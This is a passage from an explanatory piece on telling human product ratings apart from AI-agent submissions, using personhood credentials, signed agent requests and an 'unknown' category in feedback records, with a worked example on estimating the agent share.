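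Accepting more issuers weakens the limit on cheating. If a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can get one from each and cast five votes. This seems acceptable for most products, because five votes are far fewer than the thousands a script could cast.

The risk of excluding people from feedback depends mostly on what the company does with unverified ratings. If it deletes them, it loses the opinions of people who have no credential or don't want one, just as a filter can lose people who use assistive software. Keeping the ratings and labeling them as unverified lets people give feedback without a credential, and the company can still compare verified and unverified ratings.

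### A feedback record that allows for "unknown"

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a waterproof jacket. The agent signs its requests, and she approves the purchase on her phone. A week later, a four-star rating arrives from her account. The shop could store the two events like this:

| Fact | Purchase | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Which software sent it? | An agent from agent.example (valid signature) | Unknown (Chrome's user-agent string, no signature) |
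| Is there a person behind the account? | Yes, when last checked in October (personhood credential) | Yes, when last checked in October (personhood credential) |
| Did that person make this judgement? | She approved this jacket at this price (signed confirmation). Whether she preferred it to other jackets is unknown | Unknown (no confirmation) |

A user may have typed a rating herself in Chrome, or an AI browser that looks like Chrome may have submitted it. Her credential would be valid in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

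The shop should keep the type and date of each piece of evidence, because evidence can lose its value later. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. If agent.example announced that someone had stolen its key in November, the shop could find the records that relied on that key and mark the software in those records as "unknown". The result of the customer's check and a pseudonym that works only in this shop are enough, so the shop does not need to store passport details or an iris code.

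Ratings of unknown origin should not be counted as human. Suppose that of 1,000 ratings, 50 carry an agent's signature and no human confirmation, 150 were confirmed by people, and 800 have neither. Counting the 800 as human would give an agent share of 5%, but on this evidence the share could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.
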